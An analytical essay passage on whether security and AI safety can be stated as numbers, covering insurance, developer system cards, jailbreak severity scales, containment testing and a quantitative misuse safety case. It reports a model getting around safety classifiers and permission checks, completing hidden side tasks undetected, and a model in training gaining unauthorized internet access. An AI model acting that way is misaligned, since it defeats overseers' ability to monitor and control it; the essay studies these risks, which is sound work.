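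Vendors do promise things they control and can count. Kudelski commits to response times for security events and pays clients if it misses them. Allan suggested documented security designs, encryption, certifications and insurance against breaches, but insisted that these are not service levels. Of these, insurance comes closest to putting a number on security. If an insurer would pay $10 million for a stolen key and charges $200,000 a year, it presumably expects to pay out less than once in 50 years, which is 1.7 nines. The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, but policy exclusions can make a risky system cheap to insure.

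### How AI developers word their claims

AI developers mostly report results as grades and descriptions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is more careful than "never breached" because it refers to a search and specifies a severity. But the sentence doesn't give the number of campaigns or the hours testers spent, so a reader can't calculate a bound from it alone.

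The words "critical severity" need an agreed meaning too. Shortly after the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was developing a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly so that developers could describe risks to governments consistently. If developers settle the scale before the next dispute, it will be harder for them to adjust the definition to suit the result.

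The September system card also contains a figure that looks like four nines. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. That figure counts only the cases the monitoring caught, and 0.01% of ten million outputs would still be a thousand cases. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

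OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but its rule for accepting the remaining risk sets no maximum probability. The company places a model in a tier according to its capabilities, allows for "appropriate safety margins" and reaches a "holistic judgment". It also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". These correspond to the events that void the vault's claim.

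By autumn OpenAI was describing a more demanding kind of argument, the safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in late September the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, includes safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other things, thezvi worries that the guidelines rely on a list of risks that could leave out the one that matters.

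The November account also describes continuous tests of containment, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Continuous testing largely solves the problem of expiry, because a stronger model joins the attackers as soon as OpenAI has one. But the attempts probably aren't independent, and a failed attempt is weak evidence of security if the model wasn't really trying.

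OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training nevertheless got limited access on 20 September, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Like Kudelski's response times, this delay is something the company can measure and largely control, but it does not measure how often a model will escape.

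### A safety case with numbers in it

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives an example of a quantitative claim about an AI assistant. In the example, a hypothetical developer claims that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

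A red team measures how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many novices would still bother. The yearly harm is

a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The developer subtracts the harm that novices would have caused without the assistant, so this threshold is relative, as in the nuclear goal.

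Suppose that without safeguards an attempt needs 100 hours of work and then succeeds 10% of the time, and that 40% of novices would work that long. Safeguards add 200 hours, and only 5% would work for 300. The safeguards can still be broken, but with ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes falls from 0.4 to 0.05 because more novices give up first.

The claim covers only the next month, and the red team tests continuously. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to do harm even with the assistant's help. A developer who could fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be in time. The vault has no such grace period, because the damage is done once somebody has the key. Clymer and colleagues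 leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn against being so cautious as to "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

### A number or a level?

In *Security cannot be measured*, Meneely asks whether Windows, Mac OS X or the White House is the most secure. People have broken into all three, and the three serve such different purposes that comparing them may not be fair. This is a good argument against a single security score for everything, but a weaker one against the claim about the vault, which concerns one kind of attacker trying to get one key.

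A more practical objection is that owners can buy a better number by hiring more teams. A company that hired 299 cheap, incompetent teams could claim two nines, while one that hired twenty excellent teams could claim less than one nine. People also tend to repeat a number without its conditions, and "86% secure" would be as misleading as "99.99% secure". Reporting a level instead of a number is less likely to suggest false precision, and it can be enough for a decision. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions, a decision that required no estimate of absolute risk. The Common Criteria's ratings of attack potential likewise let buyers compare smart cards without anyone calculating the chance of a breach.

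Nobody can tell how far apart risk levels are. Anthropic's September system card raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold. The level also has the same fault as "99.99% secure", because it combines the risk with the company's confidence in its estimate. And nobody can calculate the risk for a year by adding up five campaigns that are each "low" risk.

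Levels can be combined with numbers if each level stands for a stated numerical range, as safety integrity levels do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly does this. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, developers must assess each systemic risk against tiers fixed in advance and quantify their safety margin, allowing for gaps in their tests.

When an owner has counted campaigns, the case for publishing a number seems stronger than the case for publishing a level. The objection that the teams may be incompetent applies equally to a level, and it is a reason to publish the control's result next to the bound. A number also makes weak evidence easier to see. A vault that "withstood twenty expert campaigns" could easily be rated "high", and few buyers would guess that the same result allows a one in seven chance of losing the key to the next attacker.

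An assessor can't estimate the catastrophic risk from an AI model by running twenty trials and counting the catastrophes. A precise figure would come almost entirely from the assessor's prior beliefs, so a level such as "low" may be more honest. The developer can still make the level checkable by stating in advance what evidence would raise it to the next one.
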